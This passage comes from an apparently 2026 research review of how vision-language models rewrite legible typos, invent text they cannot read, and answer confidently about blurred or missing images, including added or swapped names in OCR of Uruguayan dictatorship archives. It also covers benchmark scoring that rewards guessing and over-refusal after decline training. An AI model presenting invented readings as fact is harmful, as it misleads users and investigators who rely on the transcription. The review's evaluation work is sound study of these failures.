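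The fitted weights on the image ranged from 0.59 to 0.93, a discount that could make a model rewrite a legible typo. But when the researchers fitted averages over many examples, the image weights for the two photo datasets rose to between 0.84 and 1.12. Part of the apparent discount may therefore come from noise in the individual measurements.

The study tests the effect of blur better than the effect of the language prior. The rival answer came from a passage in the prompt, not from the model's own expectations, which the researchers did not vary separately. When they fitted a weight for the prior preference to the data, it was close to 1 in three models, as Bayes' rule requires, but only 0.53 to 0.66 in Qwen3.5. A stronger test of the prior would keep the print equally sharp and change only how likely the text is.

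### Rewriting text that was legible

Lee and colleagues ran such a test with FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean made from web text. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page before rendering it in 9-point print. One version of a page scrambles the inner letters of words ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), another swaps letters for look-alikes ("stsndord"), and a third uses random letters ("xkpmewqi"). The Chinese pages have no scrambled version. The altered text is the correct answer, so a model that restores the original word makes an error. Lee and colleagues simply asked the general-purpose models to extract the text, without mentioning typos.

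Nobody blurred or hid any of this text. On the unaltered English pages, in the same print, 11 of the 15 systems got fewer than 1% of the words wrong. However, some look-alike swaps, such as "rn" for "m", are almost indistinguishable at normal reading sizes, so the scrambled words are the clearer test. Karamolegkou and colleagues use a similar design for Ancient Greek, and also shuffle whole words to separate predictions about word order from predictions about spelling.

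The table gives the English results for 10 of the systems. The middle columns show how many percentage points each alteration added to the word error rate (WER). The last column shows the share of scrambled-word errors in which the system returned the original word.

| System | Type | WER, unaltered | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
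| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 | 0% |
| docTR | traditional OCR | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 | 16.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.14% | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 | 53.7% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 | 58.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 | 0% |
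| GPT-5.4-mini | general VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general VLM | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general VLM | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 | 31.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 | 46.4% |

Across the 15 systems, the alterations added at most 0.72 points for traditional OCR, 3.42 for VLMs specialised in OCR and 6.90 for general-purpose VLMs. Most VLMs did worse on scrambled words than on random letters, even though random letters are further from anything in the language. That fits the Bayesian account, because a scrambled word like "sdanartd" is close to an obvious likely word, "standard", whereas ​a random string like "xkpmewqi" isn't close to any.

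The paper describes the percentages in the last column as shares of the altered words, but its own error rates imply that they are shares of the errors. olmOCR got 4.8% of scrambled words wrong, and 58.6% of those errors restored the original word, so it rewrote about 2.8% of all scrambled words. By the same calculation, InternVL rewrote about 4.8%, the most of any system. Even these models transcribed most scrambled words correctly, so rewriting is an occasional failure, which makes it harder to anticipate than a consistent one. Gardella and colleagues describe similar inconsistency in historical documents, where one Qwen model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

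Lee and colleagues conclude that systems with stronger language priors rewrite more. That explains the gap between traditional OCR and most VLMs, but not Gemini-3-Flash, a capable general-purpose model that never restored a scrambled word and lost no more accuracy than Tesseract. A model with a strong prior can still transcribe faithfully if the evidence from the image outweighs that prior. Faithfulness also doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. In a separate comparison of Qwen3.5 models, scrambling raised WER by 0.97 points for the model with 2 billion parameters, 1.48 for the one with 4 billion and 1.44 for the one with 27 billion, although the 27-billion-parameter model read unaltered pages best of the three.

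The pattern is also less consistent outside English. In Chinese, the alterations did not make Qwen3-VL-4B less accurate, but they added up to 8.6 points to the character error rate of the small Gemma4-E2B. In Korean, most models lost more accuracy than they did in English. Tesseract was not a reliable alternative for Korean, since its word error rate was 40% even on unaltered text.

### Errors on the unaltered words

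The alterations also caused errors in the rest of the page. On English pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B got 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong, compared with 0.40% on clean pages, a 7.3-fold increase. olmOCR's error rate rose ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. The error rates of Gemini-3-Flash and the two traditional systems stayed within 1.4 times their rates on clean pages.

Scrambling changed only about 7% of the words on a page, so most errors were in unaltered words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, unaltered words made up about 90% of the extra wrong or missing words. The increases in word error rate (WER) therefore don't measure how often models rewrote scrambled words.

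Models that rewrote more also tended to make more errors on unaltered words, and Lee and colleagues suggest that both have a common cause. However, they classified only the errors on altered words, so it is unclear what kinds of errors the models made on the others. Accuracy on clean pages did not predict how much scrambling affected unaltered words. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash had the same clean error rate of 0.35% per word, but scrambling multiplied the error rate on unaltered words by about six for Qwen and by only 1.2 for Gemini. A few typos in a document may therefore make the whole transcription less reliable, an effect that ordinary OCR benchmarks do not measure.

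### The earlier workshop version

An earlier workshop paper by Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 1,706 documents from arXiv papers and GitHub pages, with a larger share of altered words. It scored them by F1, which here combines the share of the correct words that a model returned with the share of its returned words that were correct. Look-alike letters in the arXiv papers lowered F1 by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 12.4 points for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, and less than a point for Tesseract.

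When the larger Qwen model got a look-alike word wrong in these papers, it returned the original word 80% of the time. The figure was 69% for scrambled words and under 1% for random letters. Tesseract, which has little language model to draw on, returned the original in about 15% of its errors on look-alike words and in essentially none of its errors on scrambled ones. It presumably restored those look-alike words by ordinary misreading, for instance by reading an "o" as the "a" it had replaced. Some of the VLMs' apparent rewriting of look-alikes must be misreading too, but misreading alone seems to produce a rate far below 80%.

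### Inside Qwen3-VL

Lee and colleagues examined the internal calculations of Qwen3-VL-4B to find where rewriting begins. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model for that word alone. They repeated this with the word scrambled, with look-alike letters and with random letters, for 2,000 cases in all.

The model processes its input through 36 layers, each of which updates the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. At every fourth layer and the last one, the researchers recorded how similar the model's internal representation was for the original and the altered word, just before it began to answer. A similarity of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. At the same layers, the researchers also recorded attention, the weight the model gives to particular tokens, for the tokens covering the highlighted word.

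The representations were almost identical up to layer 12, with a similarity above 0.999. They diverged from layer 16 onward, and by the last layer similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters. Attention to a scrambled word was 2.14 times as high as to the original at layer 4 and 1.93 times as high at layer 32, with a dip in between. Although the alteration clearly affected the model's processing, the model still answered with the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of look-alikes, but for none of the random strings.

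Rewriting occurred almost entirely where the representation had moved least. The researchers divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by their similarity at the last layer:

| Group | Average similarity | Words rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Most changed | 0.34 | 0 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0 |
| Third | 0.55 | 1 |
| Least changed | 0.73 | 19 |

The paper gives the rewriting rate in the least-changed group as 4.66%, but that figure divides the group's 19 rewritten words by all 409 scrambled words. The group contains only a quarter of those words, about 102, so the model rewrote nearly 19% of the words in the group. The pattern is therefore much stronger than the published figure implies.

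It is less certain whether this similarity causes the rewriting. The last layer's output just before the answer largely determines the answer's first token, so if the model is about to return "problem" for both "problem" and "prbolem", that output should be similar in both cases. High similarity may therefore be a result of the model having already selected the original word rather than the cause. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the representation directly or predicting the rewriting from earlier layers.

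The rise in attention is an average over all the scrambled words, most of which the model read correctly, so it may not support Lee and colleagues' view that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it. Attention was about a quarter lower in the group with nearly all the rewriting than in the most-changed group, so it may matter more than they allow.

Word length had a clearer effect. The model rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Scrambling a long word usually moves more letters, so the pixels match the original word less closely. The model rewrote only two seven-letter words, too few to tell whether the rate drops sharply between seven and eight letters, as the researchers describe, or declines gradually.

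In about another 4% of cases, the model returned a word that resembled neither the altered text nor the original. Most of these answers were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, an error that Lee and colleagues call context leakage. On an audiobook listing about the keto diet, for example, the highlighted word was "health" and the model answered "keto" however they altered the word. They suggest that the alteration changed the word's representation too much for the model to recover the original, so it fell back on the page's topic.

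That explanation probably accounts for only part of the leakage. The model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so altering the word added only about one percentage point. In many of these cases, the model may have failed to find the highlighted word. Whatever the cause, an answer can be wrong even if it matches a word elsewhere on the page.

### Telling the model not to correct

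An obvious remedy is to ask for an exact copy. Lee and colleagues tried this on two models with a prompt that warned of typos and scrambled words and told the model not to fix anything. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the increase in WER from scrambling fell from 2.04 points to 1.07. For Qwen3.5-4B it fell from 1.48 to 1.04. (These come from separate runs, so they differ from the figures in the table above.)

The instruction raised Qwen3-VL's WER on unaltered text from 0.29% to 0.66%, perhaps because a warning about errors makes odd readings more likely everywhere. As a result, although the increase in WER caused by scrambling fell by about half, total WER on scrambled pages fell by only about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. The prompt is worth using when exact wording matters and the document is known to contain oddities, but less so for clean documents.

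The researchers also switched on the models' reasoning mode, which brought little further improvement. However, Qwen3-VL produced no reasoning and Qwen3.5 produced only empty reasoning sections. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning would help models read text, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't.

Another option is to improve the evidence the model gets from the image. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes adding a component that helps a model perceive fine detail. In one example, the component also seemed to make the model keep the spelling on the page instead of correcting it. The paper leaves open whether a text-recognition model should correct misspellings at all.

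### Meaningless words on signs

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Shu, Lin and colleagues studied the same tendency in photographs. They edited a sign reading "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and one reading "PULL" to "PULLa", and found that models still gave the original words. They also built TextHalu-Bench, a test of 1,740 samples from public image collections. It emphasises isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, which are hard to guess from likely words. Some questions ask a model to list the text in a photo, and others ask it to choose among options that include look-alikes and related words.

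People scored an average F1 of 96.8 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. The best unmodified model, the small open Qwen2.5-VL, scored 48.3. All of these models are old by late 2026. The gap doesn't measure the language prior alone, because the benchmark also favours partly hidden, low-contrast and oddly lettered text, which would be hard to read even if it made sense. The edited signs and FaithC4 isolate the prior better because they change the words but not the viewing conditions.

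Shu and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside two models. At the first token where an answer went wrong, they compared the probability that each layer gave to the wrong token with the probability it gave to the right one:

tendency to err = P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(right))

Layers with more attention on the area containing the text tended to err less. The rank correlation between attention and the tendency to err ranged from −0.68 to −0.80 across three datasets, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Attention was also lower for the group of words that Qwen3-VL rewrote most often, though neither result proves that weak attention causes the errors.

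Their remedy uses this relationship without any further training. Its first part, ZoomText, estimates where the text is. It keeps the 128 image tokens that receive the most attention from the question, then discards those whose attention hardly changes between the first layer and the last, on the theory that these are background. Despite the name, it doesn't enlarge the image. The second part, Grounded Layer Correction, finds the layer with the most attention on the estimated text area and mixes a little of its output into that of the final layer:

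new output = 0.9 × final layer + 0.1 × selected layer

The blend has to be light. Replacing the final layer's output entirely made results worse on every benchmark, probably because the model's last stage had learned to work with a different kind of input.

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8 and Mini-Monkey's, another small open model, from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text poorly, gained only 0.6 points. On Mini-Monkey, asking the model to focus on the text regions before answering added 0.3 points, and retraining it on misleading questions added 1.0. Scores on six other benchmarks mostly rose slightly, so the method did not make the models worse at reading ordinary words.

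Locating the text precisely seems to matter less than the blending. Mini-Monkey gained 4.1 points with ZoomText, 3.9 with a separate text detector in its place, and at least 3.3 with either of ZoomText's two steps removed. The method adds computation and requires access to the model's internal layers, so people who use Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT through a hosted service can't apply it. The best corrected model still scored 43 points below humans.

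## Why models answer instead of saying that text is unreadable

When the pixels don't determine a string, a model can either use its language prior to produce a plausible one or respond that the text is unreadable. A common explanation for why models so often produce a string starts with how developers score them.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I can't read this". If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

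p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a guess never scores worse than admitting the text is unreadable, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right.

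The benefit of guessing depends on the question. The eye exam's five-character codes use 22 symbols, so there are 22⁵ = 5,153,632 possible codes.

| What the model must supply | Chance that a blind guess is right | Penalty at which guessing stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Five-character code | 1 in 5,153,632 | about 1/5,000,000 of a point |
| Last four digits of an invoice number | 1 in 10,000 | about 1/10,000 of a point |
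| One of four options | 1 in 4 | 1/3 of a point |
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | 1 point |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that always guesses on a thousand unreadable items would gain about 250 points if they were four-option questions, but almost certainly none if the answers were random codes. This scoring therefore strongly encourages guessing among options but provides almost no incentive to invent a random code.

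Character error rate gives partial credit for a guess. Inventing the last four digits of an invoice number scores slightly better on average than leaving them out, because four random digits match the true ones in an average of 0.4 places.

### Where the argument comes from, and objections to it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument about language models in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and developed it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They trace the problem to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so a model trained on error-free text still produces wrong birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by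 benchmark scores, and most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked for the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

One of their examples is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

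The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the best score, but it doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does. In an experiment reported in the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule with every question. The models abstained more often when the rule penalised errors more heavily. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four ended with negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Either the models overestimated how often they were right, or they had a habit of answering that the stated rule only partly overcame. Years of benchmarks that didn't penalise errors could have produced such a habit, but so could other things.

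*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the benchmark explanation and adds others. One is training on human ratings, which can reward a confident answer whether or not it is right. Another is fine-tuning that makes a model's probabilities more extreme than the evidence justifies. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That result has little bearing on small print because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and "I can't read this" is a correct answer to a question about an illegible label.

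It is also unclear how far an argument about factual questions applies to reading. None of the ten benchmarks tests transcription. If the incentive applied directly, models should guess on multiple-choice questions and say the text is unreadable when asked to read a random code.

### Codes that were too small to read

Vohra and Xu predicted that models would answer confidently more than 70% of the time on the eye exam images in which the code's print, as received, was less than half the model's readable size. They treated a reply as confident in either of two cases: the model said that it could read the code, or it put its confidence at 70 or more out of 100.

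By this measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were confident on 98% of the images, and the other five models on 0% to 14%. But in all of their confident answers, Sonnet and Sol had said that the code was unreadable, and the high number was their confidence in that judgement. Each of the other five models could have falsely claimed to read the code on at most 14% of the images.

Developers can easily repeat the confusion over the 98%. A prompt that asks for a confidence score should define it as the probability that the transcription is right. Otherwise, a program that accepts any score above 70 may accept a code because the model gave a high score to its answer that the code was unreadable.

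The exam also made it easy to admit failure. The model was asked each time whether it could read the code, and nothing in the image hinted at the characters. The clerk who needs an invoice number doesn't usually ask whether it is legible, and the visible prefix suggests a format for the rest, so the low rate of false claims may not hold for invoices.

### Details lost in photographs

The same models behaved differently with photographs. Vohra and Xu used 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, including everyday scenes and satellite images. They added the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell" to each question and scored it as wrong. Their accuracy figures therefore have the flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because a model can earn a point by guessing but not by choosing that option.

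The replies themselves are more informative. To find details that the whole photo had probably lost, the researchers picked out the questions that a model got right when they also sent the photo cut into tiles, but not when they sent it whole. This is how the models had replied to the whole photo:

| Model | Could not tell | Wrong answer, confidence below 70 | Wrong answer, confidence 70 or more |
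|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

(The 38% and 46% are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.) OpenAI's models are missing because the service had rejected most of these photos.

Claude and Gemini chose a wrong answer about equally often, in 43% to 51% of these cases. Claude usually gave these answers a low confidence score, which an agent can use as a signal to zoom in, but Gemini never did. With either model, someone who saw only the chosen option would have no sign that it might be wrong.

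The table probably understates how often the models guessed, because a lucky guess from the whole photo counts as a right answer and drops out of the comparison. If a quarter of guesses were lucky, Sonnet would have guessed on about 58% of the lost details and Flash on about 50%. Some other cases in the comparison are due to chance, since each model also got between 8 and 37 questions right from the whole photo and wrong from the tiles. Judging by the gains in accuracy, the comparison covers roughly 75 to 125 questions per model, which is too few to draw much from the difference between 5% and 9%, but the gap between the two vendors is far larger.

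The researchers collected one answer per question, so they couldn't measure how often a model would switch between guessing and saying that the text is unreadable if asked again. They also ran every model at a low reasoning level. More reasoning might lead a model to check whether the detail is visible, or it might produce a longer justification for the same guess. A confidence of 70 from Claude may also not be equivalent to a 70 from Gemini.

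Claude's useful confidence scores are not typical of earlier results. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested three VLMs on corrupted images and found them overconfident in most experiments. The models' confidence estimates got worse as the corruption increased, which is when users need them most.

The hedges a model adds unprompted are a poor substitute for a confidence score. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of text-only models, found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time, compared with 64% for hedged answers, so the lack of a word like "probably" is weak evidence that an answer is right.

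### Is it the format of the question?

Vohra and Xu believe that the question format explains much of the difference between Gemini's caution about codes and its confidence about photos. They argue that a model must read a code exactly, but can always make a plausible guess on a multiple-choice question. This is consistent with the calculation in the scoring argument.

But the two tests differ in more than format. The codes were clearly marked but far too small to read, whereas a detail in a photo may be half visible, or the model may have accurately described the wrong object. Format also can't explain why Claude and Gemini differed, because both received the same questions. A cleaner test would ask for the same unreadable code outright in half the trials and offer four possible codes in the other half.

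Models can also invent text when asked open questions. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single pieces of text in charts from scientific papers and asked eight models about them without mentioning the blur. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding", but GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

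The study separates text that nobody could recover from text that a careful reader could infer. A blurred dataset name is usually unrecoverable, but a reader can work out a blurred value above a bar from the bar's height and the axis. After people reviewed the choices, 228 unrecoverable targets and 215 inferable ones remained. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply mentioned a problem, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was right.

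| Model | Unrecoverable: admitted it when asked directly | Unrecoverable: admitted it in a description | Inferable: share of direct answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 3% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the unrecoverable targets. (This and its 8% add up to more than 100% because a reply such as "obscured, but it appears to be X" counts as both.) It was also the best of the eight at describing undamaged figures, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so being good at reading charts doesn't guarantee that a model will flag what it can't read.

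Inferable and unrecoverable text need different treatment under the threshold from the scoring argument. GPT-5.2 was right 59% of the time when it answered about inferable text, which justifies answering if a wrong answer loses 1 point but not if it loses 3. When the models answered about unrecoverable text, they were right only 5% to 14% of the time, so abstaining is better even if a wrong answer loses only a sixth of a point. For inferable text, a model would serve the user best by giving the inferred value and saying that it is an inference, because refusing to infer anything would lose useful answers.

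These questions had no options, so a list of choices can't be the only thing that prompts invention. A chart's topic and other labels suggest plausible candidates for a missing label, much as a list would, whereas a random code on a grey background offers no such clues. Having a plausible answer available may therefore matter more than the question's format. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception, since it reported that the text was unreadable in most cases despite having the same context. The confident photo answers from Flash and Flash-Lite therefore may not generalize to every Gemini model.

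Oamen and colleagues suggest that a "must answer" bias also contributes. GPT-5.2 reported the blur in 23% of its open-ended descriptions but in only 8% of its replies to direct questions. The researchers attribute this to training on human ratings, which may favour definite answers. The evidence is thin, because six of the eight models, including Gemini, reported the problem more often in reply to direct questions. The two rates are also hard to compare, because a description can leave out a blurred label altogether. When the same GPT-4o judge graded descriptions in another part of the study, it caught only 2 of 30 cases in which people had found hallucinated content.

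### Images that the model never received

If having a plausible answer is enough for a model to invent details, it might do so even without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without the pictures. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

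Some of the questions asked the models to read text. Gemini 3 Pro read a non-existent licence plate as "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. It also transcribed a non-existent handwritten note as a reminder to check the expiry date on some milk. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the same note as an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough".

Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence. This made the inventions more frequent, with most models producing them 90% to 100% of the time. A line saying that the message had one attachment also raised the rate. Both additions may have had this effect because they imply that there is an image. This matters to developers because, if an upload fails, a program's standard prompt still refers to an attached invoice, and the model may return an invoice number for a file that never arrived.

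Text-only models also tend to overlook missing material. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked the context needed to answer them. The models noted the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted.

A missing image is an extreme case, because a shrunken image still gives the model some evidence. But the reply alone can't show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image, as an indirect sign of which answers depend on it.

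The study also bears on the scoring argument, because it shows that image benchmarks reward answers given without the images. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 44% without them, while random guessing would get about 20%. The wording of a question can make a guess much more likely to be right than the number of options suggests.

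GPT-5.1 scored lower, however, when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that answering about an imagined picture is different from deliberate guessing. That would count against the idea that the model estimates its chance of being right before it answers. But the added instruction also told the model to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, so being told that the image was missing may not be what lowered the score.

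### What training leaves out

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain these inventions without reference to benchmarks. During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and the training adjusts it to make that answer more probable. The benefit of looking at the image is the difference between two uncertainties:

benefit = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

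H measures how uncertain the answer is, given what follows the bar. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the benefit of using the image is close to zero, and training barely distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that ignores it.

This part of the explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than transcription. When a random code from the eye exam is legible, the image supplies all the information about the code, about 22 bits, so a model that ignored the image would do very badly in training.

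Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contain no examples in which the image is missing or mismatched and the correct response is to decline, so training doesn't determine what the model does in those cases. Unreadable text could be a worse problem, because training rewards guessing if a page is too blurred to read but comes with its full transcription.

To test their explanation, the researchers trained 15 versions of 10 models on blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct response. The versions gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of such images before the training and 3% to 18% afterwards. General training in refusing did not have this effect, which supports the idea that the missing examples matter. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer about good images too, at rates of 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

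The two explanations are compatible. Missing examples could create the habit of answering, and penalty-free benchmarks could give developers little reason to remove it.

The prompt can strengthen or weaken that habit. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) asked VLMs to classify ambiguous and out-of-place images. Newer and larger models did better than older ones, but they still tended to follow the instruction so strictly that they confidently labelled images that fitted no category. When the researchers told the models to abstain if uncertain, the problem nearly disappeared in several tests with everyday photos. In those tests, the models could evidently tell clear images from unclear ones but didn't act on the difference until the prompt gave them the option to abstain.

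The same instruction didn't work for classifying the shapes of galaxies, because the models lacked the knowledge of galaxies needed to recognise doubtful cases. Permission to abstain therefore helps only where a model can detect a problem. Wang and Nalisnick didn't test small print, but the eye exam suggests that recent models can often recognise a code as illegible. It is easy to tell a model that "illegible" is an acceptable answer. Many data-entry prompts instead require an invoice number for every file, in a format that has no way to mark a digit as missing.

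## Degraded documents and identifiers: errors that look correct

Adding "illegible" to a data-entry prompt takes a minute. Finding out how often a model has invented something in the thousands of pages it has already transcribed is much harder because, as with the clerk's invoice number, one invention hardly changes the character error rate (CER) or word error rate (WER) of a full page. Suppose a page in an archive contains the sentence "Carlos Pereira was detained on 12 June 1976 and released in August." Two systems transcribe it:

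| System | Transcription | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carlos Pereira was dctaincd on 12 June 1976 and re1eascd in August. | 4/67 = 6.0% | 2/12 = 16.7% |
| B | Carlos Ferreira was detained on 12 July 1976 and released in August. | 4/67 = 6.0% | 2/12 = 16.7% |

A reader can correct System A's two words without seeing the original. System B changed the man's name and the month of his detention. Searching the archive for Pereira will miss the page, and searching for Ferreira will bring up a record about somebody else.

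Gardella and colleagues recommend marking the names, dates and identifiers on a page in advance and scoring them separately. On that measure, System A gets both the name and the date right and System B gets neither.

### Typewritten records from Uruguay

Their recommendation comes from a study of 175 pages from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of over three million pages, most of them from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mainly typewritten reports by government agencies. The scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise. Investigators use such records to identify victims, so a wrong name can do harm.

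Gardella and colleagues tested 17 systems: four traditional OCR programs, ten VLMs specialised in documents and three general-purpose VLMs. They ran them all locally because the archive is sensitive. If a system accepted free-form instructions, they told it not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The table lists error rates for some of the systems.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
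|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | general VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 | general VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Surya-OCR | specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| docTR | traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | specialised VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% |
| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

On a typical page, the best VLMs were far more accurate than any traditional program. But Qwen in reasoning mode did so badly on a few pages that its mean character error rate (CER) was more than six times its median. docTR, a traditional program, had a lower mean CER than 9 of the 14 VLM configurations, so the paper's conclusion that VLMs consistently do better holds for the median word error rate but not for every measure.

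On some of the bad pages, models left out large parts of the text or got stuck repeating the same output, often after a long row of dots. These failures raise the CER, so checking the scores would reveal them.

Gardella and colleagues compared transcriptions with the original pages. They published examples of hallucinations, a term they use for both confabulation and rewriting, but did not count them. The study therefore shows that systems with low error rates invent text, but not how often, or whether the system with the lowest CER invents the least.

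The clearest example of confabulation comes from a patch of a page with no recoverable text. Most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words there, although they could have used the "[ilegible]" marker, and different models wrote different words. If the pixels had determined the text, the models would probably have agreed.

Other examples came from clear text. In lists of people, some models added names that weren't on the page. Elsewhere they replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. This is the rewriting of legible words described earlier, but with a more damaging result.

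The ratio of word error rate (WER) to character error rate (CER) gives a rough idea of what kind of errors a system makes. Wrong letters scattered over a page spoil more words than the same number concentrated in a few words, so they produce a higher ratio. Median WER was 4.4 times median CER for docTR and 2.9 times for Qwen in reasoning mode.

In *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, Urbanski and Peters applied the same reasoning to 15,840 images, made by blurring, darkening or tilting 720 exam questions. For three older VLMs, CER was only slightly below WER, so Urbanski and Peters infer that the models got whole words wrong. Missing or added passages would also bring the two rates close together, so the comparison alone can't identify invented text.

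### Two tests that mostly measure accuracy

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, measured how far accuracy falls when images are damaged. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions, of which 482 are about documents, receipts, signs, screenshots and similar material, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They damaged each image in five ways (glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and artificial snow), at three strengths each, and tested 18 models and model combinations.

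One of their measures is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps under the worst of the 15 conditions:

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy on damaged images / accuracy on clean images

Retention, the share of its clean-image accuracy that a model keeps in its worst conditions, averaged 0.83 for the document group and 0.68 for charts, tables and diagrams. In the chart, table and diagram group, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beat Gemini-3-Flash on clean images, by 78% to 72%. But Qwen's retention was only 0.62, compared with 0.86 for Gemini, so in their worst conditions Qwen was right about 49% of the time and Gemini about 62%.

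Asking models to reason step by step had a mixed effect. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 49% to 76% on clean charts, tables and diagrams, and from about 31% to 45% in its worst condition, but retention fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. Cheng and colleagues take the drop in retention as a sign that reasoning doesn't reliably protect against the worst failures, but the gain in worst-condition accuracy matters more to someone who needs the answer.

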